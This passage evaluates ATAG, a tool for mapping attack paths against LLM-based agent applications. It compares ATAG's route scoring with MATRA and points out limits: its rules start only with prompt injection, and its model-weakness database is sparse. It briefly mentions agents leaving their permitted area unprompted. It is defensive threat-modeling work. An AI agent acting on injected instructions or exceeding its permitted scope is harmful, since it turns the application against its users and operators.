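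ATAG also scores each route. When several alternatives lead to the same point, it uses the score of the most dangerous one, as MATRA does. When several conditions must all hold, ATAG multiplies their scores, while MATRA uses the lowest. A long chain therefore scores lower in ATAG than in MATRA, and its score may be too low if the steps depend on one another.

Both case studies are weak evidence that ATAG would find an attack nobody had thought of, because Gandhi and colleagues worked out the attacks first, wrote rules that describe them and then confirmed that the graphs contained them. They call ATAG semi-automated because someone has to supply the application description and the rules. They also leave open how well it would work on larger systems.

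ATAG's published rules have two other gaps. Every chain in them starts with prompt injection, so a graph built from them can't show an agent that makes a mistake or leaves its permitted area unprompted. And a route appears only if the database of known weaknesses has an entry for the model in question. That database had 44 records on 37 model versions, drawn from three papers and the group's own attacks. Both applications used GPT-4o mini. If the developer replaced it with a model that has no entry, the route would disappear from the graph, and the application would look safer only because nobody had recorded an attack on the new model. A team that uses ATAG should record a new model as having every known weakness until a test gives a reason to remove an entry.
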